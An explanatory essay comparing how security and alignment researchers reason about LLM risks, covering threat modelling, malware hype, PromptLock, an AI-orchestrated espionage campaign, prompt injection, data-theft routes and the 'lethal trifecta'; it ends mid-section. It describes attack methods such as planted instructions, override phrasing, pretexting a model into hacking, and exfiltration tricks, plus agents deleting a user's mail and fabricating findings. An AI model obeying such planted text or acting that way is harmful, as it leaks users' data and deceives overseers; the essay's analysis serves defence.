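# How the information security community came to frame the risks of large language models

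## How security researchers and alignment researchers each reason about threats

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to produce new text. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, companies built LLMs into search engines, code editors and mail programs, and soon let them take actions as well as write. An LLM that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or sending mail, is called an agent.

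Security researchers and alignment researchers both had reason to worry about the risks of large language models (LLMs), but they started with very different approaches. Information security (infosec) is the field that protects computers, networks and data from attackers. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Since 2022, people in security have described LLMs as hype, as flawed software, as a new tool for attackers and as a possible adversary in their own right. Those descriptions are hard to understand without knowing how people in security think about threats.

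In a hypothetical case, a company gives its staff an LLM email assistant that can read the inbox, open files on the shared drive and send mail. The assistant forwards a confidential file, the price list for a bid, to an address outside the company. The mail log records the time and the recipient but not the reason, and there are at least three possible explanations. Someone outside the company may have sent an email with hidden text telling the assistant to forward the file, and the assistant treated that text as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. An employee who wanted to leak the file may have talked the assistant into sending it. Or there may have been no attack, and a manager had asked the assistant to get a supplier's signature by Friday, which it could do most quickly by sending the price list.

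### Building a threat model

A security practitioner begins with a threat model, a statement of what needs protecting, from whom, what that adversary can do, and what counts as failure. Shostack (2017), in *Threat Modeling*, reduces the work to asking what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well. He starts from the system because attackers are harder to list. In practice, an architect, a tester and a security specialist stand at a whiteboard and argue about how the system actually works. They draw its parts and the data flowing between them, then add a dotted line for each trust boundary, where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system.

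For the email assistant, one trust boundary lies between incoming mail and the assistant, since any stranger can put text in an inbox. Another surrounds the model, which probably runs on another company's servers.

The next terms are the asset, which is the thing of value (here the price list), and the adversary. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a threat model in terms of attackers, their capabilities and their objective, and much depends on the capabilities. A stranger can send mail but can't open the shared drive, while an employee can type requests straight to the assistant and may already have the file. A filter on incoming mail hinders the stranger but not the employee, so a claim that the assistant is secure means very little unless it specifies the adversary.

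Security researchers usually define failure as the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that nobody reads information without authorisation, integrity that nobody changes it without authorisation, and availability that authorised people can use the system when they need it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sorted violations into unauthorised release, modification and denial of use, with firing a bullet into a computer as an example of the last. The forwarded price list is a breach of confidentiality. If the assistant had altered a price, it would have breached integrity, and if it had emptied the inbox, availability.

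Shostack uses a longer checklist, STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Elevation of privilege covers a problem that the three properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability leave out. An attacker who plants text for an assistant to read may have no right to open a file, but can use the assistant's permission to open it.

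Saltzer and Schroeder also called security a "negative kind of requirement". The system has to prevent every unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, someone would have to anticipate every threat. A thousand correctly handled emails are therefore rather weak evidence that the assistant is secure, because an attacker needs only one that goes wrong. The usual response is to limit the damage a failure can do. Under least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs, the assistant could open only the files for its current job.

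The case in which nobody attacked fits this scheme awkwardly. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a US government standard, defines a loss of confidentiality as unauthorised disclosure, with or without an attacker. But Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of protection excludes features that only prevent mistakes, and it is hard to say whom the file needed protecting from when the manager, the supplier and the assistant's maker all meant well. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, warns against paying exaggerated attention to adversaries, so the field can recognise failures that don't involve one, although most of its tools assume that somebody wants the file.

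### Who the security community is

"The security community" is shorthand for people who often disagree. Here it covers software vendors and their in-house security teams, companies that sell security products, independent researchers, bloggers, academics, and government agencies such as NIST, the US standards body.

Security researchers have argued in shared forums since the 1990s. In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman describe one of the most important, a mailing list named Bugtraq that Scott Chasin founded in 1993, where people writing from NASA addresses discussed flaws with hackers writing from domains like crimelab.com. Relations with vendors were worse. When a programmer released a tool in 1997 that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, Microsoft denied that it exposed a security flaw. By 2002 Bill Gates was calling security the company's highest priority, and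 Microsoft later hired some of its former adversaries.

That made hackers respectable, but they still disagreed. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats*, say the period left an open debate over "security for whom and from what". No person or body speaks for the field, and a government advisory and a researcher's blog post can contradict each other.

### Habits the field had formed by 2022

Even so, security researchers share some habits, such as demanding a working demonstration. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a stated security rule of a system, and an exploit is a working method that turns the flaw into an actual breach. People will dispute the flaw until they have seen the exploit. Jericho (2017), in *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!*, reconstructed the origin of the best-known slogan on the subject. In about 1995, a Microsoft spokesperson dismissed a flaw, which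 Jericho could not identify, as theoretical. Members of the Boston hacker group L0pht wrote the exploit, and the group adopted the motto "Making the theoretical practical since 1992", referring to the year it was founded.

The attitude has lasted. *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, a 2026 study by Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, interviewed 16 people who write such demonstrations, and one said that "only the code counts". They disagreed on how much code was needed. For some, a crash was enough, while others wanted a program that anyone could run with the same result.

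The L0pht story can support either side in debates about AI risk. It explains why security people are slow to accept a danger on argument alone, but it also describes a company that dismissed a flaw as "theoretical" and turned out to be wrong.

By 2022, researchers with a working exploit usually reported it to the vendor. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for security flaws, gives a vendor 90 days before publishing a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes 30 days after the release. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, says the aim is to reduce the adversary's advantage while the flaw is being repaired.

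This was a compromise between older camps. Supporters of "full disclosure" on Bugtraq had published flaws openly to force vendors to act, while opponents thought this armed attackers and came close to extortion. The terms of the compromise are still changing. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, kept the 90-day deadline but added a public notice, within about a week, that a report exists. One developer interviewed by Al Alsadi and colleagues rarely gives vendors the real code, after hearing of submissions that appeared online a few days later.

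Vulnerability disclosure assumes a vendor who can fix the flaw. Someone who finds that planted text made an email assistant leak information can report it to the assistant's maker and set a disclosure deadline. But if the flaw is the model's tendency to put finishing the job above discretion, there is no obvious line of code to patch.

Security researchers also distrust FUD, "fear, uncertainty and doubt", their name for scare marketing. Florêncio, Herley and Shostack (2016), in *FUD*, define it as unfalsifiable claims that spread those feelings. Their examples include trillion-dollar estimates of cybercrime that can't be traced to an accountable source. They blame incentives, because many people in security benefit when threats look big and hardly anyone benefits from sizing them accurately. Exaggeration also distorts priorities, since a threat inflated tenfold looks small beside one inflated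 a thousandfold. They recommend persistently asking where a number came from.

The security writer Anton Chuvakin disagreed, defending FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt) as "risk management at its best", a view that Shostack + Friends Blog's *Just say 'no' to FUD* (2009) set out to rebut. The test that Florêncio and colleagues propose is easy to apply to claims about the assistant. "This email makes this assistant forward this file in six tries out of ten" passes because a colleague can check it, while "AI will leak all your secrets" fails.

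### Failure without an attacker

Alignment research had a different origin from security research. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the term "AI safety" to discussions from the mid-2000s about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. Participants worried about how to keep such a system controllable and beneficial, so they saw the system itself as the threat. The community that grew out of these discussions was small in 2022. Its members worked at AI companies, universities and nonprofit organisations, and much of their debate took place on blogs and forums. Some studied the models available at the time, while others reasoned about systems that did not yet exist.

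The influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, connected AI safety to ordinary engineering. According to Lin and colleagues, it reframed AI safety as a problem of accidents in machine learning, such as harmful side effects, and treated protection against malicious people as a separate but closely related field.

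The reasoning starts from a goal. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they train a system towards something they can measure. The system gets better at scoring well, and wherever the score and the wish come apart, a better score can mean a worse result. Take the manager who wanted a signature by Friday. Let *T* be progress on that task, let *L* be 1 if a confidential file leaves the company and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c* be the cost of a leak. The manager wants the assistant to maximise

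*U* = *T* − *cL*

but suppose that training rewarded *T* alone. The assistant will then send the price list whenever sending it gains anything at all on *T*, while the manager would want that only if the gain were larger than *c*. Making the assistant more capable doesn't close the gap. A better searcher finds more ways to raise *T*, and some of those leak files too. No attacker appears anywhere in the formula.

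The sketch is crude, since an LLM does not contain a neatly defined *T* and researchers dispute how far trained models behave like optimisers. But it conveys what alignment researchers mean by misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intended.

Rescorla, who writes from the security side, describes a real case with no attacker, in which an agent tried to delete all the messages of its user, a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment. Rescorla puts the case on the same scale as the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine turns the world's resources into paperclips, though as a much less severe example. But Rescorla explains it more plainly than an alignment researcher might, saying that the model generated incorrect output and the software around it carried out that output because it happened to be a command to a tool.

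A model's mistake and a wrong goal can leave identical traces in a log, so no one can distinguish them from a single forwarded file. In principle, many runs could separate them, because mistakes should vary from run to run, while a wrong goal should skew the model's behavior in the same direction each time, and more strongly as the model improves.

### Adversarial machine learning

Years before ChatGPT, a third group was working between security and alignment, in a field called adversarial machine learning, which studies how to craft inputs and training data that make models fail. An evasion attack alters an input so that the model misreads it, while a poisoning attack corrupts the data from which the model learns. Lin and colleagues also list attacks that recover training data from a trained model, reveal whether a particular record was in the training set, or copy the model.

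Rescorla cites two famous demonstrations, a pair of glasses from 2016 that fooled face recognition and a 3D-printed turtle from 2018 that a classifier labeled a rifle. The attacker often needs no access to the target. An attack built against one model frequently works on another that does a similar job, because the two tend to fail in similar ways.

A security practitioner would recognise most of this, since there is an adversary with stated capabilities and an objective. The weakness was less familiar, because it came from a rule the model had learned rather than from a coding error. No one had chosen that rule and no one could fully read it, which is much closer to what bothers alignment researchers. Security practitioners were also used to patching weaknesses, but Rescorla writes that nobody yet knows how to prevent such attacks and that complete prevention may be impossible.

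### What each would ask about the forwarded file

If planted text caused the leak, the security practitioner asks how a stranger's text crossed the trust boundary and gained the authority to move a file, and why the company let the assistant send attachments outside without a person's approval. An adversarial machine learning researcher would instead reword the planted text a few hundred times, count the successes, and try the best versions on other companies' models. Alignment researchers have less to draw on here, though they might ask why training left the model so ready to act for someone other than its user.

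If the employee is malicious, a security practitioner first asks whether they had a right to the file. If they did, this is an ordinary insider leak and the assistant matters little. If they didn't, the assistant gave them access that the file system had withheld, and the practitioner will want to know whose permissions it was using. If the employee instead found wording that got the model to produce something its developer had trained it to refuse, that is a jailbreak. It interests both security and alignment researchers because the training failed.

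When an assistant sends out a file without an attacker's involvement, the alignment researcher's questions come first: what did training reward, and would the assistant do the same with more access and less supervision? The security practitioner wants to find the permission that allowed the file to leave, much as they would after an attack.

Rescorla turns that indifference to causes into a policy. An agent can go wrong because the model or its provider is malicious, because the model errs or receives poorly phrased instructions, or because an attacker feeds it bad input. Since nobody can rule these out, Rescorla advises treating the model as "maximally malicious" and relying on limits to what it can reach. Those limits make an assistant less useful, since it can do little without opening files or sending mail. The advice also depends on the model being unable to get past the limits. This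 is easy to believe of a program that sorts email, and alignment researchers mostly don't dispute it in that case, but they doubt it for far more capable systems.

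## The view that LLM threats are hype or old problems

In the winter after ChatGPT's release, much of the security field's argument about LLMs was over whether a chatbot could help a beginner write malware. Sceptics have answered this alarm and later ones in four ways, often several at once. They say that the attacks don't work, that they work but criminals could already do the same thing, that the alarm is marketing, and that it draws money and attention away from basic defence.

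The claims that attacks on LLMs don't work, that they are old, that vendors exaggerate them, and that they waste security teams' time each need separate evidence. A failed demonstration is evidence that an attack doesn't work, but only on the model tested. A decades-old attack can still ruin a company, and a vendor with a product to sell may still be right about a threat. Even if AI attacks were real and new, worrying about them could be a poor use of a security team's time if ordinary defences also stopped them.

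### ChatGPT and the malware stories

In December 2022, researchers at the security company Check Point used ChatGPT to build a complete attack, from the phishing email (a message that tricks the reader into opening a file or giving up a password) to the malicious code. Another company, CyberArk, presented malware that would use ChatGPT to keep rewriting its code to get past antivirus software, and alarmed headlines followed.

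Marcus Hutchins, who blogs as MalwareTech, was well placed to check claims that ChatGPT could write malware. He had written malware for about a decade before he became famous in 2017 for stopping WannaCry, a program that spread by itself from computer to computer, encrypted people's files and demanded payment. In an interview for CyberScoop's *Reality check*, he said it took him three hours to get one working piece of code out of ChatGPT, even in Python, a fairly easy language. The chatbot could write a routine that encrypted files, but it usually failed when he asked it to join that routine to the other parts of a ransomware program.

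Hutchins described another test in MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023). He asked for a program to steal cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in to websites, from the Chrome browser. The program had a placeholder where the username belonged and looked in the wrong folder for his computer. It read Chrome's database as the wrong kind of file and did not try to decrypt the cookies. Even if it had worked, it would only have printed the cookies on the victim's own screen.

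Hutchins spotted these errors because he already knew how to write a cookie stealer. A beginner would not have known why the code did nothing, and someone able to fix it hardly needed the help. He mocked the idea of a "Schrodinger's hacker" who is brilliant at designing malware but can't program or use Google. Check Point's Sergey Shykevich partly agreed, telling CyberScoop that an attacker had to know exactly what to ask for.

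Most of the rest of the post describes what criminals could already do. Code that keeps changing defeats antivirus software that looks for known code, but Hutchins said modern products also watch how a program behaves. He added that criminals could already buy "crypting services" that hid malware better than CyberArk's method. A scammer with poor English could use Google Translate or pay a freelancer, and could make a convincing phishing email by copying a real one from a bank and changing the text.

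He also thought criminals were trying ChatGPT because security companies had spent months advertising it as a hacking tool. Those he saw discussing it on forums were selling access to the chatbot, showing off programs they could have written anyway, or asking why their code didn't work. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* describes something similar in a hacking forum's "Dark AI" section, where much of the discussion was about getting around ChatGPT's restrictions. Trend Micro sells security products, so it had little to gain from playing down the threat.

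Hutchins's tests were good evidence about ChatGPT in February 2023, but they soon went out of date. He expected models to improve, and thought their filters would improve too and keep unskilled attackers out. That assumed attackers would keep using models through companies that could filter their requests. He still thought LLMs could do harm. Troll farms and tech support scams employ hundreds of people to chat with their targets, and he thought an LLM might do some of that work if it cost less than the staff.

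### Schneier's signature

In May 2023 Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on security, signed a one-sentence statement, coordinated by the Center for AI Safety, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two days after it came out, he took part of this back in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, writing, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction."

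He had focused on the comparison rather than the word "extinction". He considered AI, like pandemics and nuclear weapons, a danger worth serious effort but not panic, and he thought that matching the effort the world puts into future pandemics was "a really low bar". He concluded that he should not sign group statements.

Schneier based much of his reasoning on the problems being old. He quoted his own 2018 book, where he had argued that most of the risks of driverless cars were already present in internet-connected cars with drivers. He worried about catastrophe from AI and robots because they act directly on the physical world and because one flaw can break every machine of the same type. But he expected to see new dangers coming, since merely annoying machines would arrive before belligerent ones. Many alignment researchers would dispute that inference. It holds if dangerous abilities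 grow slowly and failures are easy to see, but a model that hid its aims would give less warning.

### PromptLock and the 80% figure

In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware and named it PromptLock. The program sent its built-in prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that people can download and run on their own hardware. The model wrote short scripts to list the victim's files, inspect them, copy some out and encrypt them. In 2023 Hutchins had counted on companies to filter requests or close accounts, but no company controlled PromptLock's access to the model.

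ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload files for antivirus programs to scan. ESET wrote that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept or unfinished and that nobody had seen it used in an attack. Then a team at New York University got in touch to say it was theirs. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of the team's paper, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded it during final testing. He thought the story had spread so widely because people presented the program as "in the wild". ESET added a note about its origin but stood by the words "first known".

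Sceptics have since cited PromptLock as an example of hype. It is a good example, but it is weaker evidence that such attacks don't work. The NYU team reported in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) that its prototype could carry out an attack from searching the victim's files to writing a tailored ransom note, even with modest models. Raz said that none of the major antivirus products had detected it. But the team had left out several things that a real intruder needs, including ways to stay on a machine and spread to others, so the experiment couldn't show how the program would fare against a defended company.

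In the same month, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data and extort money in a campaign against at least 17 organisations, including some in health care and emergency services. SecurityWeek concluded that AI-powered ransomware had arrived, although PromptLock was only a prototype.

The sceptics' best evidence of exaggeration was *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management. It stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security. The researchers had linked 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks in their records (80.83%) to groups that used AI.

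That second number is the total for the eight gangs in the paper's list of prominent AI users. The paper counted every attack by those gangs, whether or not AI was involved. If LockBit, the largest gang, had used a chatbot only once, to edit a ransom note, all 815 of its attacks would still have counted. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, though both date from 2017. The figure spread anyway. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), an article on a security news site, reported that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks.

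Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of these gangs, asked where the number came from, as Florêncio and colleagues recommend. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes his verdict, "almost complete nonsense". Hutchins said that he had laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the method. MIT Sloan took the paper down. Siegel said that the authors were revising it and that their main points were that ransomware gangs were using AI more and that somebody should find a way to measure this. Those points are reasonable, but they don't justify a figure given to two decimal places.

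Beaumont also argued for his own view, and part of that argument appears in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. Three years into the generative AI boom, the firms that investigate break-ins still found that attackers got in with stolen passwords or through unpatched devices. "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing," he wrote. His evidence is strong on how attackers get in but weaker on what they do afterwards, because a gang that enters with a stolen password could still use a model to sort through the files it takes.

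### Anthropic's espionage report

A model's developer can see things that incident responders can't, because it has records of what its users asked for. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

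Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. A human picked the target, and Claude scanned its systems, looked for a flaw and wrote an exploit, which in one example took one to four hours. A human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. The group got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences and by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude was unreliable, sometimes claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

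Security readers had good reason to complain that the report gave no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that let others check for the same attack. Anthropic said that it had notified the affected organisations, but nobody else could search their own logs for the group or compare its methods with those of known Chinese hackers. ESET's much shorter post on PromptLock listed seven file fingerprints. Anthropic also had to correct its summary the day after publication. The summary had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic meant thousands in total, often several per second.

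Almost a year later, the security blog flyingpenguin was still making a version of this complaint. *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* says that Anthropic detected the operation, attributed it and wrote it up, "and nobody corroborated". Anthropic did have an interest in the story, since it sells AI and advised security teams to try using AI for defence. But it was also admitting that spies had used its product and that the product made things up. The missing indicators are a reason to treat the details as uncertain, especially the 80 to 90% figure, but they aren't evidence that the campaign never happened.

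People who thought the problems were old could find support in the report. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools that professional testers also use, and their own programming mainly connected those tools to Claude. Anthropic drew the opposite lesson, reasoning that if ordinary tools were enough, a shortage of skilled people had held other groups back, and a model could now do much of those people's work. The two sides largely agree about the techniques but disagree about whether cheap skilled labour makes an old attack into a new threat.

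### Hutchins on "machine speed"

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, published in September 2026, is the fullest statement of the sceptical case. In it, Hutchins rejects security vendors' warnings that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can keep up with them.

Hutchins begins with worms, programs that spread by themselves. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003 SQL Slammer doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers. None of these worms used AI. An LLM is slow by comparison, and Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

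Many serious attacks still depend partly on people. After a ransomware gang breaks into one computer, someone usually works by hand to gain more powerful accounts and reach the rest of the network. Hutchins thinks a simple script could do most of this, and that the gangs haven't written one because their attacks already succeed often enough. When they want better tools, they buy them from other criminals, which is cheaper than building something with AI.

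Hutchins then turns to a graph of average "breakout time" from the security company CrowdStrike. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. The average had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and reached 29 minutes by 2025. The fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike also counted 89% more attacks by groups that used AI, but Hutchins finds little evidence that AI explains the speed.

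For the sake of argument he then grants that it does, and says that buying AI for the defence still wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that it takes a time *a* to raise an alert, *t* to decide whether the alert is real, and *r* to lock the stolen accounts and isolate the machines. The defenders contain an attacker with breakout time *B* only if

*a* + *t* + *r* < *B*

Many AI products on sale shorten *t*. In Hutchins's example, *r* is 30 minutes and *B* is the average, 29 minutes, so the defenders lose even if *a* and *t* are both zero. In many organisations *r* is far longer, because several departments have to agree before anyone disconnects a machine.

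Hutchins's cost argument uses a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. Claude Mythos Preview, then widely considered the best model for hacking, took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had nobody defending it. Hutchins put the price of an attempt at $2,500 to $12,500, which works out to roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and said a gang could hire several people for that. He acknowledges that the model's success rate was still climbing when its budget ran out. The cost argument has aged worse than the rest of the essay, because newer models have since beaten a harder test network far more reliably and for less money.

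His advice is to "do the basics". Intruders often move across a network by copying a scrambled password left in a computer's memory after an administrator logged in remotely. One Windows feature moves such passwords out of reach, and another gives every machine a different local administrator password. Firewalls can stop employees' computers from connecting to each other. Speed does not help an attacker who finds no passwords to steal and cannot reach other machines. A separate dispute arose the same month over whether such measures would also stop a rogue AI that built its own network of hijacked machines.

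The argument for basic defence holds even if Hutchins is wrong about how many attackers use AI, so it is the hardest of the sceptical claims to refute. But by his own account, many organisations don't do the basics, because the work is expensive and gets in the way of business. If AI lets more people attack those organisations, the damage will increase even though the advice is still correct.

The reply from flyingpenguin accepts Hutchins's advice but disputes his evidence. Hutchins relies on CrowdStrike's breakout times but dismisses the 89% rise, though both come from the company's data. He bases his claim that few criminals use AI on his years of seeing inside their operations, which readers can't check any more than they can check CrowdStrike's records.

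The charge of selective use is partly fair. Timing an intruder is easier than establishing that the intruder used AI, so someone could trust the first figure more than the second. AI attacks could also still be rare after an 89% rise if there were few to begin with, but neither Hutchins nor his readers know how many there were.

The blogger also disputes the dates. OpenAI opened its earlier model GPT-3 to developers without a waiting list in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. CrowdStrike's yearly averages start in 2021, so barely one of them covers a time before attackers could easily get a capable model. The reply gives no evidence that gangs used GPT-3 to move faster in 2022, but Hutchins's "before AI" trend is based on less data than he implies.

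On cost, the reply points out that only about forty approved organisations could use Mythos Preview, so its price was irrelevant to criminals. It offers cheaper examples, including the blogger's own system, which is said to have spent 75 cents to find two of the bugs that Anthropic had advertised. But finding a bug is a much smaller job than taking over a network. A more relevant example is an amateur in Addis Ababa who, by flyingpenguin's account, breached at least fourteen companies using commercial AI tools and instructions as crude as "recon this". If that is right, Hutchins left out the kind of attacker he had said in 2023 did not exist.

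### How common the dismissal was

Much of the alarm that Hutchins was answering in the first winter came from security companies, which doesn't fit well with the familiar account that security people dismissed LLM threats at first and accepted them later. Some of the alarm was measured. In January 2023 Recorded Future (2023), a company that tracks criminals and state hackers, judged that the most pressing danger came from people with little skill, such as scammers, spammers and card fraudsters. Its analysts had counted over 1,500 mentions of using ChatGPT for malware, in closed forums and on dark web sites, though they noted that much of the code was already public.

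Other experts who spoke to CyberScoop that winter held intermediate views. Asaf Cidon of Columbia University expected ChatGPT to be extremely good at phishing. Drew Lohn of Georgetown University doubted that this would matter much, because phishing already worked well. He worried instead that a chatbot would guide more people through a break-in using freely available tools. He added that the field was moving so fast that everything might change in a week.

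In 2023 Hutchins said that the malware didn't work. By 2026 he guessed that AI was better at attack than at defence, and he based his argument instead on what criminals actually use and what stops them. He promised to be the first to raise the alarm when major AI attacks began.

Well-known bloggers may not speak for the people who monitor security alerts. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about using LLM tools in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025, nearly all on one large forum. In the first eleven months, 35 posts revealed whether the writer had adopted such tools. Of these, 20 were by people still evaluating them, 12 by people using them and 3 by people not using them. In the last eleven months, 181 of 312 such posts (58%) were by people using the tools and 44 (about 14%) by people not using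 them.

These practitioners shared the bloggers' distrust of marketing. They had seen earlier products oversold, and some said that ordinary automation did the job more cheaply. They were more positive about what the tools could do, with 174 favourable posts to 97 unfavourable, but posts about reliability were unfavourable by 55 to 3. Only five posts described letting an LLM handle whole classes of routine work by itself.

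Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than their colleagues, and the researchers couldn't verify anyone's job. The researchers also selected discussions about tools for defenders, so the posts offer little evidence of how dangerous the writers thought LLMs were when attackers used them. Someone could use ChatGPT every day to write database queries and still dismiss AI ransomware as hype.

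## The view that LLM applications have a new kind of injection flaw

Two months before ChatGPT came out, a few developers noticed that a stranger could take over software built on an LLM by writing to it in plain English. This problem was different from the one in the malware stories, which were about what criminals might do with an LLM.

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter. He asked the model to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore his directions and print a joke phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase. Goodside then warned the model that the text might contain tricks and that it must carry on translating, but GPT-3 printed the phrase again.

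The next day the developer and blogger Simon Willison named the flaw prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) called it a security exploit because people were already building products that join a fixed instruction to whatever the user types and send the result to the model. A customer of a translation service built this way, for example, can type something that overrides the instruction. Willison also got GPT-3 to reveal the fixed instruction, which a startup might want to keep secret.

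That same week a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to threaten the US president and accuse a senator of being the Zodiac Killer.

Prompt injection was a problem security people could work with. It had an adversary who controlled part of the input, a trust boundary between that input and the developer's instruction, and a demonstration that anyone could repeat. They could study it without deciding whether LLMs were overhyped or would one day be dangerous.

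### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, a flaw that web developers had known for more than two decades. SQL is a language for querying databases. A careless website might look up a visitor by joining pieces of text:

`"select * from users where username = '" + username + "'"`

If the visitor types *anna*, the database searches for that name. But if the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a second command, the mark ends the name early and the database runs the command, which might delete the whole table.

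The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it, `select * from users where username = ?`, and supplies the name separately. The database then treats whatever fills the gap as a name, even if it looks like a command.

Willison hoped that AI companies would offer something similar, with separate slots for the instruction and the data. One version of GPT-3 already had two slots, and text in the data slot could still hijack it. An LLM reads its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text, and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. With a parameterised query, the database fixes the command before it processes the data. An LLM processes the developer's instruction and the data together, so any word in the data can change the effect of the instruction. Developers can put markers around the data, but the markers are tokens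 too, and they work only as well as the model has learned to treat the text between them as data.

Other fixes failed almost as quickly. Goodside suggested putting the data in a strict quoted format, and another user found a way around it. Some people proposed using a second model to detect attacks, but someone then wrote an attack that also included an instruction for the second model to report nothing wrong.

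Four days after naming the flaw, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that his amusement was turning to "genuine concern". He knew how to prevent SQL injection, but no amount of testing could assure him that a defense against prompt injection would stop a phrase he hadn't thought of. If a filter caught 99% of attacks, attackers would look for the other 1%, and each new model version might respond differently and break existing defenses. He quoted an engineer known as glyph, who pointed out that the older injection flaws were errors of syntax, which a programmer can correct, but English has no formal syntax to enforce.

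### Text planted for someone else's assistant

Goodside's examples were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the application. This often does limited harm because the attacker mostly affects only their own output, such as a translation they requested. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks in which the attacker and the user are different people. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a piece of code and waits for someone else's application to read it.

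The researchers tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built with GPT-4. Bing's sidebar could read the page a user had open, and it followed instructions on that page even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers sorted the dangers by their effect on the victim, using categories familiar from other attacks, such as data theft, fraud and denial of service. One danger was a worm, an email that makes an assistant send the same text to other people. They compared reading retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, which is one of the most serious things a security flaw can allow.

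Their demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible but not how often they would work. New attacks have appeared as the products have developed. In 2026 the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described an attack on coding agents used to check whether a software library is safe. Text scattered through the library's source code could make the agent run the attacker's program on the user's machine. Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) that criminals were developing tools to use against agents.

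### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The email assistant that forwarded the price list had all three capabilities. The way to prevent such theft is to remove one of the three.

The rule is useful because people can apply it without estimating how easily the model can be tricked. Willison listed 17 reports by researchers of this kind of theft since April 2023, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. This stopped the theft, although the model was still as easy to fool. But a user who connects tools from several vendors can recreate the dangerous combination, and no single vendor can prevent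 that.

*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2026) collects examples of vendors that tried to stop LLM applications from leaking data but missed a way for it to get out. Salesforce let its agent load images only from approved domains, but the registration of one had expired, so researchers bought it and used it to receive customer data. Anthropic's chatbot could open only certain web addresses, including links on pages it had already visited. A researcher used a set of those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic fixed the flaw.

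The rule covers data theft but not sabotage, because an agent that can't send anything out can still delete files or give its user a false summary.

### The NCSC's objection

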